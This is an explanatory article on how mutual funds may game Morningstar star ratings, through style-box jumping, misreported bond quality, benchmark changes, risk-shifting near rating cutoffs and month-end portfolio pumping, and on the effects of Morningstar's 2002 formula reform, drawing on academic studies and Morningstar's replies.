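The extra stars disappeared within about three years on average. That is weak evidence about gaming, because the Wall Street Journal's study showed that new stars often disappear much faster than that.

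### Reasons for drift that have nothing to do with stars

Style drift is a fund's move away from its stated or earlier style through a change in the kind of securities it holds. If Cohen and colleagues are right, box jumping is one deliberate form of it. For *Style Drift in Mutual Funds*, Sha and Osterrieder reviewed 91 papers and found that researchers disagree about whether drift reflects managers' skill or self-interest at investors' expense. Estimates of the share of funds that do not fit their stated objectives range from 9% to 40%, partly because researchers define a misfit differently.

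A fund can drift without trading. If its money is split evenly between medium-sized and large companies, and the large ones rise 50% while the others stay flat, it ends up with 60% in large companies. The companies in a successful small-company fund may also grow until they are no longer small.

New money has a similar effect. A $100 million fund that divides its assets equally among 100 stocks invests $1 million in each. If the fund grows to $5 billion, each position becomes $50 million, a tenth of a company worth $500 million. The manager will probably start buying larger companies, because trading that much of a small company's stock would move its price.

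Managers also change style on purpose because they expect another kind of stock to do better, which is called factor timing. In *Investing Outside the Box*, Scherbina, Bai and Hilscher (2026) found that the sensitivity of funds' returns to common sources of risk and return changed over time, through both trading and passive drift. The changes were especially large after quarters with extreme returns or flows. Managers with a record of making changes that raised later returns significantly outperformed other managers in the following month. A rule that kept every fund in its box would remove this source of return.

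Even so, a manager who times styles well is not necessarily good at choosing stocks within a style. Craig Lazzara and colleagues at S&P Dow Jones Indices, quoted by IFA, write that such moves "may be commendable, but they are not evidence of skill at stock selection".

None of this easily explains why upgrades outnumber downgrades. Suppose a fund is on the border between growth and blend. If growth stocks have done well, the fund probably trails the growth funds and leads the blend funds, so moving to blend raises its rating. If growth stocks have done badly, the same move lowers it. Drift unrelated to past returns should therefore produce about as many downgrades as upgrades.

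A fund may drift into a new category because its holdings have risen in value, and this could produce more upgrades. A medium-company fund whose stocks have soared may enter the large-company category with an excellent record, which looks even better beside funds that did not share in those gains. But Cohen and colleagues found that the funds most likely to switch categories were trailing their peers.

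A more plausible innocent explanation is that the manager hunts for bargains, buying stocks that have fallen and avoiding stocks that have risen. This moves the fund toward weak styles and away from strong ones without any thought of stars. Near the borders, the trades would look much like box jumping, but they would have looked the same before 2002, when they could not affect ratings. Kim (2024), the MIT thesis that became the study, reported that the patterns were absent before 2002. If that was true of the trades as well as the ratings, bargain hunting is an unlikely explanation.

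### Morningstar's reply

Morningstar told Investment Officer that it saw no evidence for the findings. A spokesperson said that Morningstar assigns stars by category, which uses a 36-month average, rather than by style box, which is a monthly snapshot. Because of this lag, managers could not reliably predict whether changing their holdings would change their category or rating. In its own analysis, Morningstar found that funds were more likely to lose stars than gain them after a category change. Jeffrey Ptak, its head of ratings, suggested that a 2002 change in how Morningstar assigned funds to style boxes might explain some of the results.

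Kim answered that the study also looked at categories based on three-year averages, though it called them style boxes. The team had also extended the data to 2022 and found the same patterns. This makes Ptak's explanation less convincing, because a change of method in 2002 is unlikely to have produced extra upgrades for two decades.

The 36-month average would delay a manager who wanted to change categories, but not necessarily by much. Suppose a fund has been one unit on the growth side of a border, on whatever scale Morningstar uses, and its manager moves it to five units on the other side. A simple average of 36 months reaches the border after six months, because 30 months at +1 and six at −5 add up to zero. A fund that starts five units from the border and moves to five units past it needs 18 months.

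The average also makes the result easier to forecast, because most of the months in it have already happened. Most of the returns behind the stars are already known too. In its 2016 notice, Morningstar told fund companies that they could not predict a rating with certainty but could estimate one, for example by ranking a fund's 35-month MRAR against its category. A company could do the same calculation for a neighboring category, but it would still have to guess how Morningstar's analysts would classify a borderline fund.

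The two sides disagree about a fact that it should be possible to check using Morningstar's records. For every fund that has changed its official category, someone would need to calculate two ratings for the same month, one in the old category and one in the new. The difference between them would be the effect of the move, separate from the effects of that month's returns and of other funds opening or closing. Morningstar could publish the results for each fund, leaving out cases where it redrew the categories itself.

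Even a majority of upgrades would not prove that managers intended them. Researchers could test for intent by calculating which box each fund would have ended up in if its manager had not traded, which separates price movements from decisions. They could then check whether managers traded toward weaker boxes more often after June 2002 than before. Cohen and colleagues identified fund companies and managers that jumped but declined to name them, so outsiders can't easily check individual cases.

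### Bond funds that reported safer holdings

Chen, Cohen and Gurun (2021), in *Don't Take Their Word for It*, accuse bond funds of giving Morningstar inaccurate reports of what they own. Credit-rating agencies grade bonds from AAA, the safest, down through BBB to the risky grades known as junk. Morningstar's style box classifies bond funds by credit quality and sensitivity to interest rates. To fill it in, Morningstar asked each fund what percentage of its holdings had each grade, and relied on the answers.

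Funds also file complete lists of their holdings with the SEC, but these are hard to summarize. The average active bond fund owns more than 600 bonds, compared with about 100 stocks in an active stock fund. One fund listed seven different McDonald's bonds.

Chen and colleagues calculated each fund's credit quality from its SEC filing and compared it with the fund's own summary. In 2018, up to 31.4% of the funds in the high- and medium-quality boxes belonged in a different box. Nearly all the errors made funds look safer, whereas random mistakes would have gone both ways.

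The misclassified funds returned 3.05 basis points a month (about 0.37 percentage points a year) more than the funds they appeared to resemble, but no more than funds that were equally risky. They had 0.38 more stars on average, charged 0.114 percentage points a year more, and were 12% more likely to have inflows. Misclassification tended to begin after a run of especially bad returns, at funds with younger managers and many share classes.

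Morningstar replied in 2019 that the differences almost always came from bonds that its software did not recognize or could not match with a credit rating. Chen and colleagues had assumed that these unrated bonds were risky, and Morningstar gave an example of a fund whose unrated bonds were not. Chen and colleagues then left out every fund that held any unrated bonds, and the results remained. They also found that the unrated bonds had yields like those of junk bonds, and that funds holding them did worst when the junk bond market crashed. These tests largely answer the objection.

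Morningstar's other objection is stronger. It awards stars within categories, such as "multisector bond", which it assigns by different rules from those for the style box. PLANADVISER's *Is Bond Fund Misclassification a Serious Problem?* quotes Ptak as saying that a manager who gamed the style box might not change the fund's category at all. Morningstar asked for a list of funds in the wrong category, but Chen and colleagues could not supply one because they had defined misclassification by style box. They replied that their findings also held when they compared funds within categories.

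Both sides can be right about the stars. Chen and colleagues themselves attribute the extra stars to the funds' riskier bonds, for which Morningstar's formula deducts too little. The earlier example of a bond fund that gained by borrowing shows the same weakness. A false report hides this risk from investors without moving the fund to a weaker category. Investors put less money into a fund they think is risky than into a safer-looking one with the same stars.

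The dispute was still unresolved after the paper appeared in the Journal of Finance. PLANADVISER reports that Morningstar asked for the data and methods and the team declined to share them, while the team said it had used Morningstar's own data and published formulas. Two investment professionals told the magazine they wished the paper had named specific funds. A short list of funds with their reported and actual holdings would have let readers check the central claim.

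### Choosing a new benchmark

Fund companies have more freedom over the index they show beside their returns. The SEC requires each fund to compare its performance with at least one appropriate broad market index, so that investors can see how much value the manager has added. The fund chooses the index, may change it with little justification, and may compare its past returns with the new index. It has to mention the old index for only a year.

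For *Moving the Goalposts?*, Mullally and Rossi (2025) collected funds' benchmarks by hand from prospectuses. They report in *How Mutual Funds Change Benchmarks to Manipulate Performance* (CLS Blue Sky Blog) that 1,050 of 2,870 funds changed benchmarks from 2006 to 2018, an average of 2.27 times each. The past returns of the added indexes were lower than those of the existing ones by 0.83% over one year, 2.39% over five years and 4.81% over ten. A fund that had trailed its old index by three points over ten years could therefore appear to have beaten the new one by 1.8 points.

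A fund might have a good reason to change its index, such as a new strategy. But the added indexes had even lower returns when Mullally and Rossi compared them with the indexes that best matched what the funds actually held, so a search for a better match does not explain the choices. Funds were more likely to change benchmarks if they had high fees, poor returns or outflows, or if brokers sold them. (Mullally and Rossi would require funds to keep comparing past returns with the index they used at the time.)

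Changing its benchmark doesn't change a fund's stars, because Morningstar chooses the category in which the fund is rated. A new benchmark can still influence buyers. Over the five years after a change, funds that had switched took in $70 million more than funds that had not, although Mullally and Rossi found that the funds that switched continued to trail their peers. The new benchmark may not account for the whole difference, since a company that rewrites its prospectus may also be spending more on marketing.

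A fund can also attract money by changing its name. Sha and Osterrieder cite a 2005 study by Cooper, Gulen and Rau of funds that changed their names to suggest a different style. These funds received abnormal flows of about 28% over the next year, with no improvement in performance. Since 2023 the SEC has required funds whose names suggest particular investment characteristics to keep at least 80% of their assets in matching investments.

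## What do funds do when they are close to a rating cutoff?

A fund just below a cutoff can gain the new money that comes with an extra star if it has a little good luck, and it loses almost nothing if it has a little bad luck. This makes risk attractive even if it doesn't raise the fund's average return. Suppose a fund will finish the month one unit below the cutoff with average luck, and luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. The fund then has a 16% chance of crossing. If the manager doubles the standard deviation, perhaps by holding fewer stocks, the chance rises to 31% because the fund needs only half a standard deviation of good luck. A fund one unit above the cutoff should avoid that change, which would lower its chance of staying above from 84% to 69%. Economists call changing a fund's risk for such reasons risk-shifting.

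A manager might instead find a way to add a small, certain amount to the result. If g is the distance below the cutoff and s the spread of luck, the chance of crossing is Φ(−g/s), where Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a value. A larger s and a smaller g help different funds:

| Units below the cutoff | Chance of crossing | With the spread doubled | With 0.1 units added |
|---|---|---|---|
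| 0 | 50% | 50% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 40% | 34% |
| 1 | 16% | 31% | 18% |
| 2 | 2% | 16% | 3% |

Doubling the spread of a fund's possible results doesn't change the chance of finishing above the cutoff for a fund exactly at it, and helps most for a fund about 1.4 units below. A small certain gain helps most at the cutoff, and it protects a fund just above the cutoff as much as it helps one just below. If managers respond to the stars, funds some way below a cutoff should take more risk, funds above it should take less, and funds very close to it should look for small gains.

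Morningstar's deduction for risk discourages the gamble, though it is slightly too small for funds with short records. *Shooting for the Stars* (Sastry, 2018) showed that MRAR is biased upward when calculated from a limited number of months, and that the bias grows with a fund's volatility. By a rough calculation, the bias over 36 months offsets about an eighth of the deduction. Extra risk therefore still lowers a fund's expected score, and a manager near a cutoff would take it for the wider spread of possible scores.

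### Contests within a calendar year

Economists first looked for risk-shifting in funds' competition over yearly returns. Keith Brown, Van Harlow and Laura Starks in 1996, and Judith Chevalier and Glenn Ellison in 1997, started a large literature on funds that are behind at midyear. These studies usually find that such funds become more volatile in the second half, apparently because their managers hope to catch up. Chevalier and Ellison also found that investors respond more unevenly to performance at young funds, where each extra point of return attracts more money than the last, which gives those funds more reason to take risks.

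Jeffrey Busse challenged the midyear finding in 2001 with daily returns, which showed no sign that losing funds raised their risk more than winning ones. Busse attributed the earlier result to the use of monthly returns. Volatility estimated from six monthly returns has a typical error of about a third, compared with about 6% for half a year of daily returns. Monthly returns can also mislead if a fund's gains tend to follow gains from one day to the next. They then vary more than the daily risk would suggest, and a change in this day-to-day pattern looks like a change in risk.

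*Tilting at Windmills* (Evans, Kim and Maurer, 2024) also measured risk from daily returns, for US stock funds from 1988 to 2022. It found that the part of volatility not explained by the market, company size and value stocks had almost no relation to a fund's rank for the year so far. Lagging funds took more of this risk only in 2001 to 2003. The midyear effect may be real in some periods or for some kinds of risk, but it is an unreliable basis for predictions about stars.

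The benchmarks in managers' performance-pay contracts are a closer parallel to a star cutoff. Jung Hoon Lee, Charles Trzcinka and Shyam Venkatesan reported in 2019 that managers with performance-based pay tended to take more risk in the second half of the year if their performance at midyear was close to their announced benchmark.

### Risk near the star cutoffs

Ratings are updated monthly, so managers face twelve deadlines a year. Evans, Kim and Maurer tested whether being near a cutoff affects how much risk a fund takes. (This is Hugh Kim, who did not work on the box-jumping study.) They used the month about to leave a fund's three-year record rather than its current rank, because recent performance might affect both the rank and the risk its manager takes. A fund's rank tends to rise when a terrible month leaves the record and fall when an excellent one does.

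They counted a fund as close to a cutoff if that old return was in the top or bottom tenth among funds with the same star rating. For one-star funds they used only the bottom tenth, and for five-star funds only the top tenth. Funds close to a cutoff were 48% more likely than others to change rating the next month.

Before June 2002, Morningstar ranked growth funds against value funds, and growth funds took extra risk, especially when they were close to a cutoff. The gap in yearly volatility between growth and value funds was wider than in later years, by 1.07 percentage points for funds close to a cutoff and 0.78 points for the rest. The median fund's volatility on this measure was 3.72%. The 0.29-point difference between close and distant funds fell to 0.21 points when Evans and colleagues compared funds only with others of the same style in the same month, but it remained statistically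 significant.

This result fits the idea that cutoffs encourage risk, but it doesn't test the asymmetry in the opening example. A fund about to drop a bad month is approaching a higher cutoff from below and should take more risk, while a fund about to drop a good month is sinking toward a lower cutoff and should take less. Evans and colleagues put both kinds of fund in one group, so the two predicted effects would partly cancel. Reporting them separately would be easy and much more informative.

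Another, simpler explanation for the extra volatility is that a fund with an extreme return three years ago is more likely to be volatile in general, and volatile funds tend to stay volatile. This would have been especially true of growth funds during the technology boom. Comparing each fund's volatility in months when an extreme return was about to drop out with its own volatility in other months would remove most of this problem.

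Growth funds close to a cutoff also had better ratings. They trailed similar value funds by 0.12 stars, while growth funds farther away trailed by 0.23. Evans and colleagues take this as a sign that managers of funds close to a cutoff worked harder. Gambling could produce the same result, since it makes funds just below a cutoff more likely to gain a star.

The only evidence on funds that have just crossed a cutoff is Morey's finding that risk rose after a fund's first five-star rating. The example predicts the opposite, but regression to the mean could explain the rise.

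### Buying at the close

A mutual fund values its shares at the closing prices of the stocks it owns, so a manager can raise the fund's reported value by buying more of those stocks just before the market closes. This is called portfolio pumping. Suppose a $100 million fund owns $2 million of a small company's stock, and the manager buys another $50,000 in the last few minutes, pushing the price up 2%. The fund's existing shares gain $40,000 on paper, which adds four basis points to its return for the month. If the price falls back the next morning, that gain disappears and the fund loses up to $1,000 on the new shares.

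The gain from pumping counts in the month just ended, and the loss counts in the next one. A month later both are in the three-year record, where they cancel out. Pumping therefore raises the rating for one month, and the manager would have to do it again to keep the star. Customers who buy the fund on the day it is pumped pay slightly too much.

Mark Carhart, Ron Kaniel, David Musto and Adam Reed drew regulators' attention to the practice with a study that circulated in 2000 and was published in 2002. They found unusually high fund returns on the last trading day of the year, from 25 basis points for an index of large-company value funds to 174 for small-company growth funds. They thought the top funds were trying to finish first.

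Kim (2020), in *Do Mutual Funds Manipulate Star Ratings?*, tested whether a fund's return on the last trading day of each month from 1990 to 2018 depended on how close the fund was to a star cutoff. Kim ranked active US stock funds using returns up to the second-to-last trading day, so that the last day's trading could not affect the ranking, and measured closeness as the gap between a fund's percentile rank and the nearest cutoff, above or below.

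These ranks approximate Morningstar's. Kim used Sharpe ratios from daily returns instead of MRAR, and the resulting stars had an 83% correlation with the real ones. For funds with longer records, Kim also averaged the three-, five- and ten-year percentiles, whereas Morningstar averages the stars and rounds. A ten-year-old fund with four stars in all three periods can rise to five stars for the three-year period and stay at four overall, because its weighted average rises only to 4.2. The measured distance from a cutoff is most accurate for funds under five years old, which have only a three-year rating.

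On the last day, active funds as a whole beat the S&P 500 index by an average of seven basis points, and on the first day of the next month they trailed it by three. Funds near a cutoff gained a little more than others. In simplified form, Kim's estimate was

extra return on the last day, in percent = −0.44 × distance²

where ten percentiles count as 0.1. A fund in the middle of the three-star band is 17.5 percentiles from the nearest cutoff, and 0.44 × 0.175² is 0.0135%, or 1.35 basis points. That is how much more a fund right at a cutoff earned on average. Compared with a fund in the middle of the two- or four-star band, which is 11.25 percentiles away, the advantage was 0.56 basis points. Controls for size, age, fees and trading activity reduce these figures by about a quarter.

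A little over half of the advantage disappeared on the next trading day, although that estimate is significant only at the 10% level. *Do Mutual Fund Managers Care About Star Ratings?* (Kim, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, used only three-year ratings and found a reversal of about a third.

The effect was larger where managers had more to gain or could move prices more easily. It was 1.0 to 2.5 basis points for funds under five years old and 1.1 to 2.6 for funds that hold small-company stocks, which are harder to trade. It was several times stronger around the cutoff between four and five stars, where an extra star brings in the most money, than around the other cutoffs. It was also larger for funds with a single manager than for funds with teams, perhaps because colleagues watch each other, but the evidence for this is weaker.

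### A placebo test

Funds close to a cutoff might do well on the last day for reasons unrelated to stars. To check this, Kim deliberately calculated distances with the wrong formula, reversing the June 2002 change in peer groups so that funds were ranked within categories before the change and in a single group after it. If managers were pumping to earn stars, being close to a cutoff that no one used should not be linked to better returns on the last day.

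The real and false ranks were fairly similar, with a correlation of 0.76. But even a small change in rank can move a fund toward or away from a cutoff, so the real and false distances from a cutoff had a correlation of only 0.10. With the false distances, the extra return on the last day disappeared, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out an effect as large as the original. Index funds, whose managers have little reason to pump, also showed no effect, but that test is weaker because it had only about a fifteenth as many observations.

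The placebo result makes it unlikely that the pattern comes from a general difference between good and bad funds. But only three-star funds can be more than 11.25 percentiles from a cutoff, so Kim's comparison is largely between average funds and all the others. If average funds own stocks that rise less at month-end, that would produce some of the same pattern. The false ranking should show part of this effect, since many funds are average in both rankings. A second placebo could keep the correct formula and move the cutoffs, for instance to the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles, where crossing doesn't change a fund's rating.

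### After regulators took notice

The SEC began to investigate suspicious month-end trading after the study by Carhart and his three coauthors circulated. Truong Duong and Felix Meschke later found that from 2001 to 2011 pumping fell substantially at quarter-ends and almost disappeared at year-ends. Kim argues that pumping for stars moved to the other month-ends, which attract less attention. Converting Kim's estimates into basis points, a fund at a cutoff beat one in the middle of the three-star band on the last day by

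| Period | Ordinary month-ends | Quarter-ends |
|---|---|---|
| January 1990 to May 2002 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| June 2002 to December 2018 | 0.5 | −0.2 |

The quarter-end effect, at −0.2, is no longer statistically different from zero. The effect at ordinary month-ends also fell, by about 85%, but it should have grown if pumping had moved there. These figures look more like a general decline, with a small effect remaining at ordinary month-ends. Morningstar changed its peer groups on the date that divides the two periods, so comparing the periods cannot separate the effect of regulation from that of the new formula.

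Some fund companies may have used a less obvious method. Wang (2024) found in *Portfolio pumping in mutual fund families* that after 2002, managers of a company's less successful funds bought stocks that its star funds owned, which raised the star funds' results at quarter-ends. Kim's test measures each fund's return, not its trades, so it could detect such gains but could not show that another fund had bought the stocks.

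### How large are the effects?

The 2019 version reported an "annualized" cutoff effect of 144 to 167 basis points. To gain that much, a fund would have to earn about 0.6 basis points on every trading day of the year, but it can earn that gain at most twelve times a year.

One or two basis points would rarely change a rating. Under the earlier assumptions about skill and luck, one percentile near the five-star cutoff corresponds to about half a percentage point of return over three years, so an extra 1.35 basis points moves a fund by about a fortieth of a percentile. This may be why Reuter and Zitzewitz saw no sign that funds manipulated their returns to land just above a cutoff.

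The average could hide a few funds that pump heavily. If one fund in 50 near a cutoff added 50 basis points and the others did nothing, the average increase would be one basis point, but the fund that pumped would move up by almost a whole percentile. This would be consistent with Kim's view that managers pump rarely and selectively. An unusually high number of very large last-day gains among funds near a cutoff would be better evidence of such pumping than a difference in averages.

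Kim also estimated how pumping affects ratings, using the size of each fund's turn-of-the-month reversal (half the difference between its last-day and next-day returns). A reversal one standard deviation larger raised the chance of an upgrade by 0.77 percentage points, from a usual 7%. It also raised the chance that an upgraded fund would lose the star a month later by about three points, from a usual 29%. But a standard deviation is 33 basis points, far more than the extra reversal at funds near a cutoff, and most of it must be ordinary price movement. At Kim's average rate, that extra reversal would produce about one more upgrade per 4,000 fund-months, though funds so close to a cutoff would be more sensitive than average.

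The estimated reward is too large to believe. Kim estimates that an upgrade that comes from pumping raises the next month's flow by about 8.5% of the fund's assets, while Reuter and Zitzewitz found a jump of less than 1% at the top cutoff. Kim's method assumes that the reversal affects flows only through the stars, but investors also see the fund's return for the month, which includes the last day, and may respond to it directly.

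### Did managers mean to do it?

The 2019 version gives more direct evidence of the trading. Kim compared stocks owned mainly by funds near a cutoff with stocks owned mainly by funds far from one. The first group rose more on the last day, especially in the last 30 minutes, and the difference was greater for stocks that are hard to trade. The difference disappeared when Kim used the false distances. A manager who wanted to lift the closing price would buy in the last half hour, while general good luck would not be concentrated in that period.

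The stock test used only quarter-ends, when data on fund holdings are most accurate. But in the later paper, the fund-level effect is absent at quarter-ends after May 2002, so the most direct evidence of pumping for stars probably comes mainly from the 1990s.

Prices can't show who bought a stock or why. Gang Hu and colleagues examined institutions' actual trades from 1999 to 2010 and found that prices rose at year-end because the institutions sold less, not because they bought aggressively. A manager who waits until the new month to sell may have the same aim as one who buys to push prices up, but the delay is easier to explain. To establish intent, an investigator would need the fund's orders, their timing, and any messages about them. Repeated late purchases in months when the fund was near a cutoff, followed by quick sales, would be hard to explain innocently.

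Managers would also need to know roughly where they stood, and Kim infers from the placebo test that they did. But in the later paper, Kim, Evans and Maurer acknowledge that managers may not know their percentile rank, because it is hard to follow every competitor in real time. With the kind of estimate that Morningstar described to fund companies in 2016, managers could probably tell that a cutoff was near, but not that one more basis point would take them across it.

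Both cutoff studies also deserve some caution. Evans, Kim and Maurer's study was a working paper in December 2024, and they still listed the pumping study as one then. Both versions of the pumping study put the cutoff between three and four stars at the 77.5th percentile, but it is the 67.5th. This is probably a misprint, because the distances of 11.25 and 17.5 percentiles fit the correct figure.

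Cutoffs may also affect what funds report. Chen, Chen and You, in *Do Sustainability Ratings Induce ESG Window-Dressing by Mutual Funds?*, studied Morningstar's separate rating of how well a fund's holdings score on environmental, social and governance (ESG) standards. After Morningstar introduced it, the portfolios that funds reported at quarter-ends looked more ESG-friendly than their returns implied, which suggests that some managers bought ESG-friendly stocks shortly before the reporting date. This gap between reported holdings and returns widened more for funds near a rating cutoff.

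## What changed when Morningstar rewrote the formula in 2002?

Until the end of June 2002, Morningstar ranked all US stock funds in a single list instead of by category, so a fund's stars depended on its style as well as its manager.

The style could easily matter more. Suppose half of all funds hold small value stocks, half hold large growth stocks, and small value has returned eight more points a year over the past three years. Under the earlier assumptions about skill and luck, records within each style have a standard deviation of about 3.1 points a year. In a single ranking, the average small-value manager is about 25% of the way down and gets four stars, while the average large-growth manager is about 75% of the way down and gets two. A growth manager would have to beat the average growth fund by more than ten points a year to earn five stars. If Morningstar ranks each style separately,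 both average managers get three stars.

Ben-David, Li and colleagues (2020) recount in *Ratings-Driven Demand and Systematic Price Fluctuations* that managers of large-company growth funds complained when their funds lost their stars after the technology crash of 2000. These complaints helped bring about the reform. Don Phillips of Morningstar told the New York Times in April 2002, "Two years ago, every growth fund looked wonderful", and added that now none did.

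The date of the reform is useful to researchers because funds held much the same stocks and had much the same investors in July as in June, so a sudden break in flows or prices probably came from the new rules. But Morningstar also changed its deduction for risk on the same day, and it acted partly because of the crash, which could have affected investors and managers in other ways. Ben-David and colleagues judge that the new peer groups mattered much more than the new deduction. That seems right, because only the new groups guaranteed every style a similar mix of stars.

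### The same investors with different stars

Ben-David and colleagues followed 3,305 US stock funds from 1991 to 2018. After allowing for past returns, they found that each extra star went with additional monthly flow of 0.37% of assets before the reform and 0.48% after it. Investors chased stars at least as eagerly as before, but the stars no longer favored particular styles. The results for the nine styles, in percent a month, were

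| | Before the reform | After the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in flow between the highest and lowest style | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Gap in return between the highest and lowest style | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| Profit from buying the most upgraded style and betting against the most downgraded | 0.96 | 0.01 |

The first two rows compare each month's highest and lowest styles, identified with hindsight, so some gap would remain even if ratings had no effect. The third row uses only rating changes that investors could already see. That strategy had earned almost 1% a month, but it stopped making money after the formula changed.

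### How ratings moved the prices behind them

The strategy had worked because of a feedback loop, which didn't require any manager to game the rating. When a style did well, its funds rose in the single ranking and gained stars. Investors sent them money, which the funds spent largely on more stocks of the same style. This buying raised the stocks' prices and the funds' returns, which Morningstar then used to calculate the next stars. When a style did badly, withdrawals forced its funds to sell, which lowered prices, returns and the next stars.

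Ben-David and colleagues estimated the effect of ratings on flows and the effect of flows on prices separately. A change of one star brought extra flow of 6% to 7% of a fund's assets over two years. To measure the effect on prices, they assumed that each fund scaled all its holdings up or down in proportion to its flow, which excludes trades managers make because they have learned something about a company. When such flows increased funds' holdings of a stock by 1%, its price rose by about 0.6% in the same month, then fell back completely over the next one to two years. Prices should have stayed up if the flows had reflected real news about companies.

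The effect seems to be larger for a whole style. In the first half of 2002, the difference in flow between the top- and bottom-rated styles was 22.4% of fund assets. Mutual funds owned about 22.8% of the US market, so this came to 5.1% of the stocks' total value. Returns differed by 27.2 percentage points, which implies that buying 1% of a style raises its price by about 5.3%. This estimate is probably too high, because it attributes the entire difference in returns to flows.

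These estimates suggest that if every fund in a style gained a star, the extra money would raise the style's prices by roughly 4% to 8% before any reversal. Over a three-year record, that adds 1.3 to 2.6 points a year. In the opening example, a gap of eight points a year between average managers made a two-star difference, so this gain would add about a third to two thirds of a star. Each round of the loop is therefore smaller than the last, so the loop could amplify a trend in style returns but not keep one going forever.

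A rating change at one fund barely moves stock prices. According to Ben-David and colleagues, 132 funds own the median stock, and each holds about 0.4% of the company on average. If a new rating changed one fund's monthly flow by 2% of its assets, the price of a typical stock would move by only about 0.04%. This helps explain why Reuter and Zitzewitz found no measurable effect on returns in their cutoff study. The old ranking moved prices because it raised or lowered the ratings of hundreds of similar funds at the same time.

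Investors who used star ratings to choose a style often bought in too late. Before the reform, the most upgraded style beat the most downgraded by 0.76 percentage points a month for six months and by 0.39 for the next six, or about seven points over the year, although the 0.39 figure is not statistically significant. In the third year, it trailed by 0.58 points a month, or about seven points over the year.

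### Was it the reform or the end of the boom?

The returns of different fund styles might have drawn closer together after 2002 anyway, as the technology boom and crash gave way to a calmer market. Ben-David and colleagues repeated their comparison without the four years from mid-2000 to mid-2004, and the monthly return gap still fell, from 5.0% to 2.9%. This only partly rules out the calmer market as the explanation, because the boom of the late 1990s remains in the "before" period.

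A closer look at 2002 is more convincing. Using data from December 2001, they calculated each fund's stars under both sets of rules, which showed in advance which styles stood to gain or lose. Small value had the most to lose and large growth the most to gain. In June the first duly lost about 0.4 stars and the second gained about 0.4. Their monthly returns, compared with the average style, were

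| | January to June 2002 | July to December 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Small value | +2.6% | −0.5% |
| Large growth | −1.9% | +0.3% |

Winning streaks often end on their own, so Ben-David and colleagues ran the same test on all the other years and found no similar turn at midyear. Company profits did not change suddenly around June 2002, and neither did trading by hedge funds or other institutions outside the mutual fund industry.

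Stocks held by funds that stood to lose stars did worse after June than before, even relative to the average return of companies of similar size and value. A general turn against small value stocks would not explain that, so this is the best evidence that the ratings themselves mattered.

It is still a single event, and its timing is puzzling. Morningstar had announced the new rules by April at the latest, yet the gap in returns kept widening until the rules took effect. Anyone who understood the loop could have bet against small value stocks in May. Perhaps few traders understood it, and part of the timing may also be coincidence.

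### The decline of momentum

If style trends had been self-reinforcing, their end should also have hurt momentum strategies, which buy stocks that have recently risen and bet against those that have fallen. Ben-David, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this prediction in *Discontinued Positive Feedback Trading and the Decline of Return Predictability*. Many stock-picking strategies became less profitable after 2002, so the researchers asked whether momentum profits had fallen more than those of other strategies.

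Among 49 US strategies, the monthly profits of the five based on momentum fell by 53.4 basis points more than those of the rest. The lowest estimate, 23.9 basis points, came from a different set of 153 strategies and left out January 2008 to June 2009, when momentum strategies crashed. Even that drop would be about three quarters of momentum's earlier lead over other strategies. Outside the United States, where Morningstar had made no such change, momentum profits fell by only about 9 basis points a month.

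The foreign comparison makes a worldwide decline in momentum an unlikely explanation. But the estimates are less precise than they look, because the calculation treats the momentum strategies as independent. The strategies are variations on one idea and tend to do well or badly in the same months. Ben-David and colleagues regard the reform as only one of the likely causes of the decline.

The loop may also have made some fund managers look more skilled than they were. In another 1997 paper, Carhart reported that the best funds of one year tended to do well in the next. Before the reform, the top tenth of US stock funds by one-year return went on to beat the bottom tenth by 2.86 percentage points a quarter, after adjustment for market risk. That lead disappeared after the reform. The gap did not shrink significantly among funds outside the United States, but this is a weak comparison because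 those funds had shown no reliable persistence before the reform.

A second pattern disappeared. Before the change, funds that had attracted the most money over three years went on to trail those that had attracted the least by 1.61 points a quarter. One would expect this if inflows pushed up the prices of a fund's stocks and those prices later fell back.

### Did growth funds take more risk to keep up?

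The single ranking may also have changed how managers invested. Value stocks have historically earned more than growth stocks after adjusting for market risk, which put growth funds at a disadvantage over the long run. Evans and colleagues found that growth funds averaged 2.98 stars and value funds 3.18 from 1988 to May 2002, and that both averaged 3.07 afterward.

Evans and colleagues argue that growth managers expected to fall behind and took extra risk to catch up. They compared the gap in risk between growth and value funds before and after the reform. One measure was the same unexplained volatility as in their test of funds near a cutoff. The other was tracking error, which is how much a fund's daily returns stray from those of the index it most resembles. Growth funds exceeded value funds by the following amounts, in percentage points a year:

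| | Before the reform | After the reform | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained volatility | 1.76 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Tracking error | 1.52 | 0.58 | 0.94 |

The differences are large, about a quarter of the median fund's figure on each measure. But growth funds owned many technology stocks, whose prices swung wildly in the boom and crash, so their risk could have fallen after 2002 even if their managers had ignored the star ratings.

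Evans and colleagues repeated the test over shorter periods to rule out slow trends. The difference in unexplained volatility was 1.00 points for 2001 to 2003, and 1.26 for 2000 to 2004 excluding 2002. But these periods still compare the crash with the recovery, so they don't rule out the crash as the cause of the extra risk. If it was the cause, a shorter period could make the estimate larger.

Fees provide a better test of whether the ranking influenced risk. Some advisers charge the same percentage however large a fund grows, while others lower the rate as it grows, so they earn less from new money. The extra risk before the reform was 1.21 points at growth funds with a flat rate and 0.55 at those with a falling rate. Most of that difference remained when Evans and colleagues compared funds of the same style in the same month, which removes the crash's effect on growth stocks. This result,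 like the smaller one for funds near a cutoff, suggests that the ranking had some influence on risk, although companies with flat fees may simply have run riskier growth funds.

It is less clear that managers were responding to a disadvantage. Growth funds took the most extra risk when growth stocks were especially expensive compared with value stocks, which Evans and colleagues read as a sign that value stocks would probably do better in the coming years. But growth stocks usually become expensive by doing well, which would have given growth funds more stars under the old rules. Managers would therefore have had to worry about a disadvantage before it showed up in their ratings.

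### What the reform repaired and what it opened

The new rules removed most of the luck of belonging to a successful style, and investors who followed the stars no longer put their money into a few styles at a time. But the rules also removed some information. In the opening example, the average large-growth fund now gets three stars, although its investors earned eight points a year less than investors in small value. The stars don't help investors choose between categories, but that may be an improvement, because style trends reversed so often.

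Differences within a category can still favor some funds. Evans and colleagues looked at funds that held a smaller share of alcohol, tobacco and gambling stocks than their benchmark index. Since the reform, these funds have averaged 3.05 stars, against 3.12 for the others, and their unexplained volatility has been 0.25 points higher. Evans and colleagues call them "morally constrained" and suggest that they take risks to make up for the profitable stocks they avoid. The label is doubtful because it covers two thirds of the sample, and many of those managers may have had no moral objection to the stocks.

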